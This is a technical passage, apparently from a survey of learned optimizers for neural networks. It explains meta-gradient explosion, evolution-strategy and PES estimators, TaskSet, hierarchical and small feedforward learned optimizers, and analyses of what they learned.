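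They also adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead. The learning rate soon fell so low that training became very slow. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from the lookahead, but the learning rate then grew until training became unstable.

These experiments restarted each lookahead from the same weights. The LSTM optimizer of 2016 carried the trained network's weights from one 20-step segment to the next, so meta-training included the later parts of a run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) that this does not remove the bias. They tuned Adam's learning rate on a small MNIST network, starting from 0.001, which is close to the best value, and divided runs of 10,000 steps into segments. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the learning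 rate and the meta-loss rose. With segments of 1,000 steps or more, it moved the learning rate in the right direction. The meta-gradients from short segments, summed over the whole run, tended to point in the opposite direction from the true meta-gradient.

### How the meta-gradient explodes

The obvious remedy is to backpropagate through the whole run, but the derivative then contains a product with one factor for every step. Write one step of training as θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ; φ), where θ includes anything the optimizer stores, such as momentum. A small change in φ affects θₜ₊₁ directly, and also through θₜ:

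dθₜ₊₁/dφ = Jₜ · dθₜ/dφ + ∂F/∂φ

The matrix Jₜ, called the Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Applying this equation repeatedly gives

dθ_T/dφ = sum over steps k of J_T₋₁ · J_T₋₂ · … · Jₖ₊₁ · (direct effect of φ at step k)

In a training run of T steps, the effect of an early step is multiplied by nearly T Jacobians, so it can grow or shrink exponentially, like the error signals in an ordinary recurrent network.

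For gradient descent, J = I − ηH, where H is the matrix of curvatures. The steep task from the first section's worked example has the loss 2x² and starts at x = 1, so J is the single number 1 − 4η. After T steps x = (1 − 4η)ᵀ, and the derivative of the final loss with respect to η is

−16T(1 − 4η)²ᵀ⁻¹

| Steps | Meta-gradient at η = 0.4 | Meta-gradient at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 22.4 |
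| 10 | 0.01 | 96,000 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴¹ | 2 × 10³² |

Both step sizes are too large, since the best value is 0.25, and following either meta-gradient would correctly reduce the step size. But the two meta-gradients are so far apart in size that no single outer step size can work for both. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, proved that this happens for quadratic losses with any number of weights. The meta-loss in their proof has only one minimum, so the meta-gradient can be useless even when the meta-loss has a simple shape.

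Wang and colleagues also proved that taking the logarithm of the final loss and dividing by the number of steps, T, keeps the meta-gradient within reasonable bounds. In the example, the meta-gradient becomes −8/(1 − 4η), which is 13.3 at η = 0.4 and 5.7 at η = 0.6, for any number of steps. But standard backpropagation computes this value as a ratio of two exponentially large or small numbers, which the computer cannot represent accurately. They had to rearrange the formula by hand to make the method work. This is possible for one step size on a quadratic, but hardly possible for a neural-network optimizer.

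### A jagged meta-loss

The many valleys in a neural network's loss add another difficulty. Metz and colleagues illustrate it with the one-weight loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a shallow minimum at w = 0 and a much deeper one near 3.57. They start at w = −1.2 and vary the momentum. With low momentum, the weight settles in the shallow valley. With a little more it reaches the deeper one, and with more still it swings between the two before settling in one. After many steps, the final loss as a function of momentum has near-vertical jumps where the weight switches valleys. The derivative is enormous at a jump, and on either side it doesn't indicate that a better valley is close.

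They then trained a two-layer network with Adam for only 40 steps, once with each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping the randomness fixed. The weights followed similar paths at first but ended up far apart. In plots of a learned optimizer's meta-loss, the surface is smooth when training runs last a few steps and becomes jagged as they get longer.

This is chaos in the mathematical sense, where tiny differences grow exponentially. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, traced the same failure in simulated robots and packed disks to the product of Jacobians. For learned optimizers, the failure does not occur everywhere in the space of meta-parameters. The meta-loss was smooth along many of the directions they tried, and they chose one of ten to show the problem clearly. However, an outer loop that selects for fast optimizers is likely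 to approach the unstable regions, because the largest step size that works is often close to one that doesn't.

Truncation and clipping, the usual remedies for exploding gradients, are both unreliable. Truncation brings back the short-horizon bias, and clipping biases the gradient by limiting its size. When Metz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot by backpropagating through 400 steps, it learned to walk only within a narrow range of truncation lengths, and it didn't learn with any clipping setting they tried.

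### Smoothing the surface and combining two estimates

In 2018, Metz and colleagues replaced the meta-loss with its average over random perturbations of the meta-parameters:

M̃(φ) = average of M(φ + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution

The average blurs out narrow spikes and keeps the broad slopes. It also favours optimizers that still work when their meta-parameters change slightly.

The gradient of this smoothed loss can be estimated in two ways. One is to perturb φ, compute the ordinary meta-gradient there by backpropagation, and average over many perturbations. The other is evolution strategies (ES), which uses only the losses. It runs the optimizer with φ + ε and again with φ − ε, an arrangement called an antithetic pair, and computes

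g = ε · [M(φ + ε) − M(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of each number in ε. The outer loop averages g over many pairs. If the losses differ, g points along ε towards the higher one, and its size depends on the difference. Anything that affects both losses equally cancels.

The meta-loss from the first worked example, ½(1 − η)² + 2(1 − 4η)², has a slope of −17 at η = 0. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the losses at η = 0.1 and η = −0.1 are 1.125 and 4.525, and the formula gives −17. With ε = 0.05 it gives −4.25, and with ε = 0.2 it gives −68. Over many draws of ε, the estimates average to −17 because ε² averages to σ², but a single estimate can be far off.

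Metz and colleagues use a wavy curve to explain why ES can be more accurate than backpropagation, even though it discards information about the slope. Suppose waves of height 0.1 lie on top of a gentle bowl. If the waves are narrow enough, their slope can reach 100, so backpropagation can return values near 100 or −100. But the waves never change the loss by more than 0.1, so they can add only a limited error to the ES estimate. ES does get noisier as the number of meta-parameters grows, however, because each pair of evaluations tests only one random direction.

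Instead of choosing between the estimates, the 2018 method weights each by the inverse of its variance:

g = (g_bp / v_bp + g_ES / v_ES) / (1/v_bp + 1/v_ES)

Here g_bp is the backpropagation estimate, and v_bp and v_ES are the variances of the backpropagation and ES estimates, measured across parallel workers. If v_bp is 1 and v_ES is 100, backpropagation gets 99% of the weight. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about 10⁵ times smaller than that of ES, and later it was about 10²⁰ times larger, so noise from one estimate or the other would have swamped a fixed mixture.

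### A learned optimizer that saved time

Metz and colleagues used this method to meta-train an optimizer, a small feedforward network with about 1,000 meta-parameters that was applied separately to each weight. The network it trained was always a three-layer convolutional network with about 20,000 weights. Each task was to classify small images from ten randomly chosen ImageNet categories, with 700 categories for meta-training and 300 for testing. Over 5,000 outer updates, the segments grew from 50 steps to 10,000, so the optimizer was trained on long segments only after it had learned to handle short ones.

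The researchers compared the learned optimizer with Adam, RMSProp and momentum, tuning their learning rates separately for each task. A stronger baseline was Adam with eight tuned settings, including learning-rate decay and regularization. They tried more than 2,000 combinations of these settings in about 100,000 training runs and chose the one that did best across all the tasks.

The learned optimizer reduced the training loss faster than all the baselines, measured in either steps or computing time. It processed fewer batches per second than Adam, 80 compared with 92 on a CPU and 177 compared with 278 on a GPU, but it needed few enough steps to make up for this. It also beat the eight-setting version of Adam on most of 100 new tasks. The researchers believed it was the first learned optimizer to match existing methods in computing time.

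That version overfitted and had a high loss on test images. A second version, meta-trained on the loss on held-out images, reached a lower test loss than the baselines at about the same speed. Wang and colleagues later proved a similar result for tuning a single step size. When the data are few and noisy, tuning it on the training loss does badly, and tuning it on held-out data fixes the problem.

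The speed result applies to a narrow family of tasks. When Metz and colleagues added batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals, and repeated the meta-training, the learned optimizer no longer beat the eight-setting baseline. But the experiment did show that the method of meta-training mattered, since the combined estimate outperformed either backpropagation or ES alone. Fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps produced poor optimizers, and segments of 1,000 steps produced results that varied widely between attempts.

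### Persistent Evolution Strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) don't require storing a training run to backpropagate through it, so memory use does not grow with the horizon. But ES can update φ, the learned optimizer's parameters, only after the run ends. Truncated ES updates φ after each segment, using the losses measured so far, but this makes it biased in the same way as truncated backpropagation.

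Suppose a run has two segments, and only the loss in the second is measured. Suppose also that a larger step size in the first segment lowers this loss at a rate of 3, because the weights make more progress, and a larger step size in the second raises it at a rate of 1, because of noise. The same φ controls both segments, so the true slope is −3 + 1 = −2, and the step size should increase. Truncated ES starts both members of a pair from the same weights at the beginning of the second segment, so it measures only the +1 and reduces the step size.

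Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, corrected this with two changes. In Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), every perturbed copy continues from its own weights, and the method multiplies each loss by the sum of all the perturbations that the copy has received so far:

1. Start N copies of the inner run, in pairs, and give each copy a running sum ξ = 0.
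2. Draw a new perturbation ε for each pair. One copy uses φ + ε for the next segment and the other uses φ − ε.
3. Add each copy's own perturbation (ε or −ε) to its ξ.
4. Multiply each copy's loss in this segment by its ξ, average over the copies, and divide by σ². The result is the meta-gradient.
5. Update φ and go on to the next segment from the weights each copy has reached. At the end of the run, reset the weights and ξ.

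In the example, let ε₁ and ε₂ be the perturbations in the two segments. Half the difference between the pair's losses is −3ε₁ + ε₂, and PES multiplies this by (ε₁ + ε₂)/σ². The products ε₁ε₂ average to zero because the perturbations are independent, while ε₁² and ε₂² each average to σ². The average is therefore −3 + 1 = −2, the correct slope. Multiplying by ε₂/σ² alone would give an average of +1.

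Vicol and colleagues proved that PES gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed loss if φ stays fixed during the run. In practice, φ changes after each segment, so the current weights partly reflect older values of φ. Small outer steps limit this error.

The correction adds noise. If each perturbation in the example is either +σ or −σ, PES returns −4 when the two have the same sign and 0 when they differ, so only the average equals the correct value of −2. With more segments, ξ contains more perturbations that have little to do with the current loss. When Vicol and colleagues tested PES on a small language model reading 10,000 characters, the variance first fell as they divided the text into more segments, then rose in proportion to the number of segments. Using backpropagation for the latest segment's part of the estimate, where possible, cut the variance by a factor of 10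 to 100.

Their experiments mostly compared PES with truncated ES:

- On an artificial problem where short segments give a meta-gradient with the wrong sign, PES with 1,000 copies did almost exactly as well as the exact derivative. Truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps and needed about 100.
- On a learning-rate schedule for the same kind of MNIST network that Wu and colleagues had used, with runs of 5,000 steps, PES found the right region with segments of 10 or 100 steps, while truncated ES settled in a worse one. PES also worked when the goal was accuracy, which has no useful gradient.
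- On a simulated swimming robot, PES matched ES on full episodes with slightly less simulation. Truncated ES failed.
- For a learned optimizer of the 2018 design, training a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, PES reached lower losses than truncated ES and varied less between attempts. The runs had 1,000 steps and the segments only four.

The last test is the most relevant here, but it covers a single task and does not include the combined estimator of 2018. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020), a separate project, had already used PES. It replaced backpropagation through the run with ES on unrolls of 240 to 360 steps, then switched to PES when the optimizer stopped improving. VeLO later used ES too.

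Two papers from 2023 reduced the noise by keeping the same perturbation for the whole run. In the example, ε₁ and ε₂ are then equal, and with perturbations of ±σ every estimate is exactly −2. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison et al.) proved under simplifying assumptions that reusing the perturbation gives the lowest variance in a family of methods that includes PES. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky) reported that the variance no longer depends on the number of segments. Each paper found that its method outperformed PES, including for learned optimizers. Moudgil et al. and Huang et al. still used PES in 2026.

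### Longer runs by degrees, and Adam as a teacher

In *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept backpropagation and changed what the optimizer was trained on. They did this without changing the design of the 2016 LSTM optimizer, which by then served mainly as an example of poor generalization.

Researchers first tried meta-training the optimizer for longer. When the runs used in meta-training were short, the extra meta-training made the optimizer perform worse in 10,000-step tests, because it became more closely fitted to the short run length. Runs of 1,000 steps reduced the problem but took a lot of computation.

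They instead used a curriculum that began meta-training with runs of 100 steps, then moved to 200, 500, 1,000 and beyond. At each stage they tested the optimizer on the next length up, and stopped when a longer stage brought no improvement. This avoided the chaotic long runs that an untrained optimizer would have produced. The curriculum outperformed the best version with fixed 1,000-step runs, using less than a fourteenth of that version's 5 million inner steps.

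The other change was to have the LSTM imitate existing optimizers in some rounds of meta-training. In those rounds, Adam, plain gradient descent or Adagrad (an older method with a separate step size for each weight) trained the optimizee. The LSTM received the same gradients and learned to reduce the squared difference between its updates and that optimizer's. In the remaining rounds, the LSTM trained the optimizee itself and learned from the losses as usual. Li and Malik's objection to imitation, that small errors compound once the learner is on its own, applies less here because the LSTM also learned from its own runs.

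Chen and colleagues meta-trained only on the small MNIST network with sigmoid units, then tested on five networks for 10,000 steps each. With both the curriculum and imitation, the old LSTM reached lower training losses than RNNprop and the hierarchical optimizer. It also beat carefully tuned Adam, RMSProp and gradient descent on the two networks where they compared them. The curriculum helped more on fully connected networks, and imitation helped more on convolutional ones, which differ most from the meta-training task. Both changes also improved the two newer optimizers.

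These results mean that some of the earlier failures came from poor meta-training rather than the LSTM's design. They are weaker evidence that backpropagation can meta-train optimizers without ES, because the networks were small, the comparisons used only training loss, and neither ES nor the 2018 optimizer was among the baselines. The listed settings also keep backpropagation to unrolls of 20 steps, so the curriculum apparently lengthened the training runs but not the number of steps each gradient covered.

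The two approaches can be combined because a curriculum or a teacher changes the training runs, while PES changes how the outer loop estimates the gradient from them. The 2018 optimizer used ES with gradually longer segments, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues used PES with imitation of AdamW or Muon.

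## 2020–2021: meta-training on thousands of tasks, and what the optimizers had learned

By 2020, evolution strategies had made longer unrolls practical, but most learned optimizers were still meta-trained on very few kinds of problems, partly because a large and varied set of tasks takes a lot of work to build. A team at Google Brain built such a set and meta-trained an optimizer on a larger version of it. Some of the same researchers then analyzed simpler learned optimizers to see how they worked.

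### TaskSet

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, introduced TaskSet, a collection of 1,162 tasks. Each task consists of four functions:

- one draws the initial weights
- one supplies batches of training, validation or test data
- one computes the loss for given weights on a given batch
- one computes the gradient

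A task fixes everything except the optimizer, even choices that people usually tune, such as batch size. Two groups that use the same task can therefore compare their update rules directly.

The team designed 107 of the tasks by hand. A program generated the other 1,055 from twelve families, including image classifiers, image generators, recurrent language models, quadratic functions and the synthetic problems of Wichrowska and colleagues. Within each family, it randomly picked details such as the architecture, activation function, dataset and batch size. In one generated task, a network with hidden layers of 68, 37 and 78 ReLU units learns to classify small photographs of food in batches of 117. In another, an image model uses cosine as its activation function, an unusual choice.

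Metz and colleagues sampled this widely because they wanted to cover the problems that had mattered in machine learning over several decades, and because varied training environments had helped in reinforcement learning. A narrow recipe that always produces a usable task is also hard to write, so they started with one that was too broad and threw out tasks that crashed, that ran too slowly or that they never managed to optimize. To keep the tasks fast, they limited the size of the networks, most of which have between ten thousand and a million weights. Almost all the tasks can run for 10,000 steps on a CPU in under an hour.

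The team first used TaskSet to build an ordered list of hyperparameter settings to try on a new problem, which is simpler than a learned optimizer. They ran 1,000 settings for each of five versions of Adam, five times on every task, for a total of about 29 million training runs. They rescaled the losses so that 1 was the loss at the start and 0 was the best loss any setting reached, then built the list one entry at a time. Suppose setting A scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 on three tasks, B scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A goes first because it has the best average. C goes second despite having the worst average, because it does well on the one task where A does badly.

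The researchers were surprised that even this simple method needed more than 100 tasks before the list came close to its best performance on new ones. (Chalmers had needed about ten for his single-layer networks.) Lists built only from quadratic functions did poorly on most other families, which is a reason for caution about meta-training on synthetic problems alone. The full list carried over to much larger networks. On ImageNet, its 67th entry beat the momentum schedule commonly used for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. TaskSet does not include reinforcement learning, and on two simulated robots trained that way, the list was no better than random search.

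TaskSet also outlived its first use. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) still used its stored training curves as a benchmark.

### An LSTM for each tensor, a small network for each weight

For the optimizer in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, the team expanded the collection to about 6,000 tasks. The design resembles the three-level optimizer of 2017, but only the upper level is recurrent. Each tensor of the optimizee, meaning a weight matrix or a bias vector, has an LSTM with 64 units. Each single weight has a feedforward network with two layers of 32 units. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in *Training more effective learned optimizers*, the workshop version of the paper, give code for a complete update:

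1. The optimizer limits extreme gradients and updates running averages of each gradient and its square. It keeps five versions of both, with decay rates from 0.5 to 0.9999.
2. Each LSTM receives a summary of its tensor, such as its shape and the average size of its weights and gradients. It also receives the training and validation losses and averaged messages from the other networks.
3. The LSTM sends the same 17 numbers to every small network in its tensor.
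4. Each small network combines these with its own weight's value, gradient and running averages, and with the step number. It outputs a direction d, a magnitude m, and 16 numbers that the optimizer averages and returns to the LSTM on the next step.

The new weight is

w ← w − 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m)

With d = 1 and m = 0, the weight moves by 0.001, about as far as Adam would move it with its suggested learning rate. Without the two small constants, the first updates were so large that training became chaotic and the outer loop could not improve the optimizer.

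Unlike Adam, the optimizer takes the validation loss as an input. Every ten steps, it measures the loss on data outside the training set and expresses it relative to the recent training loss. If the training loss averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the validation loss is 0.8, the LSTMs receive the value 3. A rising value indicates overfitting, and the LSTMs can respond by changing the updates to every weight in their tensors. The meta-loss uses a separate validation set, so the optimizer can't do well just by fitting the data it monitors.

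The optimizer stores ten numbers per weight, two averages at each of five decay rates, and Metz and colleagues report that it uses more than five times as much memory as Adam. Meta-training took about 60,000 CPU cores for a month, or 5,000 CPU-years, and used roughly 200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

### Results on unseen tasks

Metz and colleagues meta-trained four optimizer designs on the same tasks, which they believed nobody had done before. The new design reached the lowest meta-loss and needed the fewest updates to do so. The other three were the 2016 LSTM, a modified version of that LSTM, and the small feedforward optimizer that Metz and colleagues had built in 2018.

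To measure the effect of the number of tasks, they meta-trained an earlier version of the new design on random subsets of the collection, four times for each subset size, and tested every resulting optimizer on the same held-out tasks. With few tasks, performance was poor and varied a lot between runs. It improved and became more consistent as the number of tasks grew into the thousands. They did not study which tasks were responsible, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding more tasks from that of adding particular kinds.

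The next comparison was with tuned versions of Adam on 100 tasks that the optimizer had not met in meta-training. Scores run from 0 for the best baseline loss to 1 for the loss at the start:

| Optimizer | Runs per task | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| Adam, one learning rate for all tasks | 1 | 0.262 | 0.093 |
| Adam, learning rate tuned for each task | 14 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
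| Best of the first 10 settings on the TaskSet list | 10 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| Best of 1,000 settings on the TaskSet list | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| Adam with eight settings tuned for each task | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.029 |

A single run of the learned optimizer matched the best of 1,000 tuned runs by the median but did worse than ten runs from the list by the mean, probably because it did very well on most tasks and very badly on a few. For example, ninety tasks at 0.03 and ten at 0.86 would give the same mean, about 0.11. Someone tuning Adam can try another setting after a failed run, but the learned optimizer has no settings to change. Its mean was also better, at 0.077, on tasks it had seen in meta-training, so some of its skill did not carry over to new tasks.

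On tasks outside the meta-training collection, the results were mixed. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the optimizer matched Adam run at the best of eight learning rates, even for some widths and batch sizes beyond those in meta-training. It diverged on CIFAR-10 when these were too far outside the meta-training range, and did worse when there was little training data. On a 14-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, it matched Adam and momentum with tuned learning rates and, unlike them, did not overfit late in training. On a 35-layer network for reduced ImageNet images, it was slightly worse than both. These runs stopped at 10,000 steps, about where the 2017 optimizer had begun to fail on ImageNet, so they don't show that the new design had solved that problem.

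### A pull towards small weights

Metz and colleagues also ran the optimizer on a function of two weights:

f(x, y) = ½(x − y)²

Every point with x = y is a minimum. The slopes for x and y are always equal and opposite, so Adam moves both by the same amount in opposite directions and leaves their sum unchanged. From (1, 0), Adam goes to (0.5, 0.5) and stops. The learned optimizer also approached the line x = y, but drifted along it to (0, 0).

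The gradient is zero along that line, so the drift must come from other inputs, most plausibly the values of the weights. This is implicit regularization, a preference for small weights that isn't part of the loss. Small weights often improve a network's performance on new data, which the meta-loss rewarded. AdamW's weight decay has the same effect, but a person has to choose its strength. The experiment does not show how much the drift contributed to the results on real networks.

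### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer's meta-parameters are the weights of a neural network, so another learned optimizer can train them. Metz and colleagues tried this by replacing Adam in the outer loop with their finished optimizer and using it to meta-train new, randomly initialized optimizers of the same design. None of the 6,000 tasks it was meta-trained on resembled this one, but over 10,000 outer updates it made about as much progress as Adam with the learning rate that worked best for runs of that length.

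The new optimizers got worse when the outer loop continued past 10,000 updates, which was also the length of the longest run in the finished optimizer's own meta-training. The finished optimizer also made no progress without the limit on meta-gradient size that the researchers had added for Adam. The experiment shows that the optimizer could handle a very unfamiliar task. It doesn't show self-improvement, because the new optimizers were no better than those trained with Adam, and no second generation followed.

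Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam altogether. They started with ten learned optimizers with random meta-parameters and had them train each other:

1. Each optimizer's meta-parameters change according to updates from an optimizer chosen at random from the population.
2. About every three hours, the system compares two optimizers on 100 tasks. It keeps the meta-parameters of the better one, together with the choice of optimizer that was training it.
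3. Half the time, the system then assigns a different trainer. One time in ten, it changes the length of the unrolls, to between 200 and 800 steps.

At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, because the optimizers training them were random too. After several days, the population matched Adam with its learning rate fixed across all tasks. Better optimizers were also better at training other optimizers, so progress sped up, and the population eventually beat Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. The run took ten days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores, or about 13,700 core-years if all of them were in use.

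The same ten networks served as both trainers and trainees, whereas Schmidhuber's 1987 scheme had separate levels. Metz and colleagues did find positive feedback, but they measured performance only on tasks from the training distribution. They also did not run the same population with Adam in the outer loop, so it is unknown whether self-training was faster or slower than the ordinary method. People had designed the network architecture, the gradient estimator and the selection procedure, which the system could not change. Early on, when the trainers' updates were mostly useless, selection probably accounted for much of the improvement.

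### Reading the state of a recurrent optimizer

None of these experiments revealed how a learned optimizer decides on an update. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2021), studied this in optimizers simple enough to analyse. Each was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with a copy for every weight and the gradient as its only input. They meta-trained separate optimizers for four tasks:

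- linear regression
- the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley in two dimensions
- a network with 8,577 weights that separates two crescents of points
- a convolutional network with 82,250 weights that classifies MNIST digits

Meta-training used exact meta-gradients through runs of 200 steps. On every task, the best learned optimizer had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each tuned over 2,500 combinations of settings.

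If h is the hidden state and r a fixed set of output weights, each step computes

h ← F(h, g)
x ← x + r · h

The analysis uses update functions and fixed points. The update function gives the change in x for each gradient g, with the old state held fixed. For gradient descent, its graph is a straight line through zero whose steepness is the learning rate. A fixed point is a state that stays the same when the gradient is constant. Plain momentum, h ← 0.9h + g, has a fixed point at h = 0 when the gradient is zero and at h = 10 when it is 1. For a GRU, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched numerically for states where F(h, g) is almost equal to h.

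**Momentum.** Near a fixed point, F is almost linear, so its Jacobian describes how the state changes. Along each eigenvector of the Jacobian (a direction that it only stretches or shrinks), the state follows

v ← βv + αg + constant

In the optimizers for the first three tasks, the state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two directions accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. Moving the state along these directions shifted the update function up or down, as stored momentum does, and each direction's eigenvalue acted as momentum's decay coefficient, β. In one optimizer for linear regression, β and the learning rate matched the best settings for ordinary momentum, and a single direction reproduced the whole optimizer almost exactly. With more meta-training, the optimizer began to beat momentum. The MNIST optimizer used several values of β at once.

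**Gradient clipping.** The update functions flatten out for large gradients, so an extreme gradient cannot cause an extreme step. Gradients rarely reached the flat part on linear regression, but did so much more often on the Rosenbrock function, which has steep walls around its valley. Some flattening is unavoidable, since a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there, but meta-training determines where the flattening begins. In the MNIST optimizer, very large gradients even produced smaller steps than moderate ones, and the researchers found no reason for this.

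**Learning-rate schedules.** To look for a schedule, they fed each optimizer gradients of zero. The state still moved from its starting point towards a fixed point, but in directions that do not affect the output, so x did not change. The slope of the update function did change as the state moved. In the linear regression and MNIST optimizers, the effective learning rate first rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that people program by hand. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule.

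**Learning-rate adaptation.** Maheswaranathan and colleagues then held the gradient at different non-zero values and found the fixed point for each. In the first three optimizers, these points form an S-shaped curve, with large positive gradients at one end and large negative ones at the other. The update function is shallower towards both ends, so several large gradients in a row move the state to where the learning rate is lower. RMSProp has a similar effect through a different mechanism. The lowest learning rates along the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum. They suggest that momentum needs a rate that is safe even for the largest gradients, while the learned optimizer can use a higher rate when gradients are small.

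The MNIST optimizer had a line of fixed points with different learning rates even at zero gradient. It also gave biases lower rates than weights, and later layers higher rates than earlier ones, although it received no information about layers. Biases had larger gradients at the start, which may be how it distinguished them from weights, but this is only a correlation.

### Whether rediscovery helps the case for learning

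One response to these findings is that meta-training is unnecessary. If a learned optimizer amounts to momentum, clipping, a schedule and an adaptive learning rate, a person can write those in a few lines and tune them. The clearest case is the linear regression optimizer that matched momentum, where meta-training used a lot of computation just to find two numbers.

The rediscovery also counts in favour of the method, which would be harder to trust if it had found nothing recognizable. The GRUs started from random parameters and received only gradients, yet they learned techniques that people had taken decades to develop, and adjusted each one to the task.

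The tuned hand-designed optimizers used as baselines had constant learning rates and no clipping, so each lacked something that the learned optimizers had. A hand-written rule with all four mechanisms, tuned as carefully, might have performed as well as the learned optimizers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues proposed distilling their findings into a compact optimizer but did not build one, and they acknowledged that they did not fully understand how the mechanisms fit together.

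The study also could not find behaviour that depends on anything except gradients. The optimizer meta-trained on 6,000 tasks also received weight values, validation losses and summaries of whole tensors, and it drifted towards small weights, which a gradient-only GRU would struggle to do. The stronger argument for learning the update rule is that there is no standard formula for combining dozens of such inputs. VeLO, that optimizer's successor, took this approach much further. However, the analysis is weakest for optimizers of this kind, and *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) still described the inner workings of learned optimizers as not fully understood.

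## 2022: a small feedforward network for each parameter

Learned optimizers with recurrent networks use a lot of memory and computation for each weight they train. The 2016 LSTM stores 80 numbers for each weight and needs about 5,000 multiplications to update it. In a network with 100 million weights, the weights take up 0.4 gigabytes and the LSTM's state takes up 32 gigabytes. The hierarchical designs of 2017 and 2020 moved much of the recurrent computation from individual weights to whole layers, but the 2020 version still stored ten numbers per weight.

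In *Practical Tradeoffs*, Metz and colleagues measured how much of this overhead was necessary and used the results to build small_fc_lopt, an optimizer with less overhead. It stores only running averages, which it calculates with hand-written formulas like Adam's. A tiny multilayer perceptron (a plain feedforward network) then turns these averages into an update, without a recurrent network. The 2021 analysis of GRU optimizers suggests that removing the recurrent network loses little, because the GRUs' learned memory worked mostly like momentum.

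### The 39 inputs

The network receives 39 numbers for each weight:

| Group | Inputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and gradient | the current value of each | 2 |
| Momentum | running averages of the gradient at three decay rates | 3 |
| Second moment | a running average v of the squared gradient, 1/√v, and each momentum divided by √v | 5 |
| Factored statistics | row and column averages of the squared gradient at three decay rates, 1 over the square root of each, and the gradient and momentum rescaled by them | 18 |
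| Time | functions of the step number | 11 |

The factored statistics come from Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer from 2018 that saves memory by storing one average per row and one per column instead of one per weight. Suppose the squared gradients of a 2×2 matrix are 1 and 3 in the first row and 2 and 6 in the second. The row averages are 2 and 4, the column averages are 1.5 and 4.5, and the overall average is 3. Each entry equals its row average times its column average, divided by 3. For example, the last entry is 4 × 4.5 / 3 = 6. Real gradients don't fit this pattern exactly, so the result is an approximation. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, this method stores 2,000 numbers per decay rate instead of a million. The averages also contain some information about the rest of each weight's row and column.

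The time inputs indicate how far the run has progressed. In PyLO, a version of the optimizer for the PyTorch programming library, their values at step t are tanh(t/x − 1), for eleven values of x from 1 to 100,000. With x = 1,000, the input is −0.76 at the start, 0 at step 1,000 and 0.96 at step 3,000, after which it hardly changes. Inputs with a larger x keep changing for longer. Metz and colleagues meta-trained on runs of 2,000 steps, during which the input with x = 10,000 only rises from −0.76 to −0.66. By step 20,000 it is at 0.76, a value it never reached in meta-training. This may be one reason why such optimizers fail on long runs.

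Many of the inputs are combinations that would be hard for such a small network to calculate, since it can't learn to divide accurately. Like RNNprop, it receives momentum divided by √v, so it can learn rules close to Adam.

### From the inputs to an update

Before the network runs, the optimizer divides every input except the time inputs by its root mean square over the whole tensor. If a tensor has four weights with gradients 0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.02, the root mean square is 0.015, and the gradient inputs become 1.33, −0.67, 0 and 1.33. As in RNNprop, normalization keeps the network from depending on the scale of one task's loss. It also removes most of the information about whether gradients are shrinking throughout a tensor, so the network has to rely largely on the time inputs to reduce its step size at the right point in training.

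The network has two hidden layers of four ReLU units each and two outputs, which makes 190 weights and biases. Meta-training also sets the seven decay rates of the running averages, for a total of 197 meta-parameters. An update takes about 180 multiplications per weight of the model being trained, not counting those needed to prepare the inputs. Later researchers often used 32 units per layer, which gives the network 2,402 meta-parameters according to *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023).

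One output is a direction d and the other a magnitude m. The optimizer subtracts

λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m)

from the weight, with both constants set to 0.001. The 2020 optimizer used the same formula. If d = 0.8 and m = 2, the step is

0.001 × 0.8 × exp(0.002) ≈ 0.0008

The constants matter most at the start of meta-training, when the network's weights are random. With normalized inputs, d is then very roughly 1 in size, so λ₁ keeps the first steps to about 0.001. The constant λ₂ keeps the exponential close to 1. If λ₂ were 1, m = 2 would multiply the step by 7.4 and m = 10 would multiply it by 22,000, so a small change in the network could ruin a run. With λ₂ = 0.001, m = 2 changes the step by only 0.2%. The drawback is that m would have to reach about 693 to double the step, so the step size depends mostly on d.

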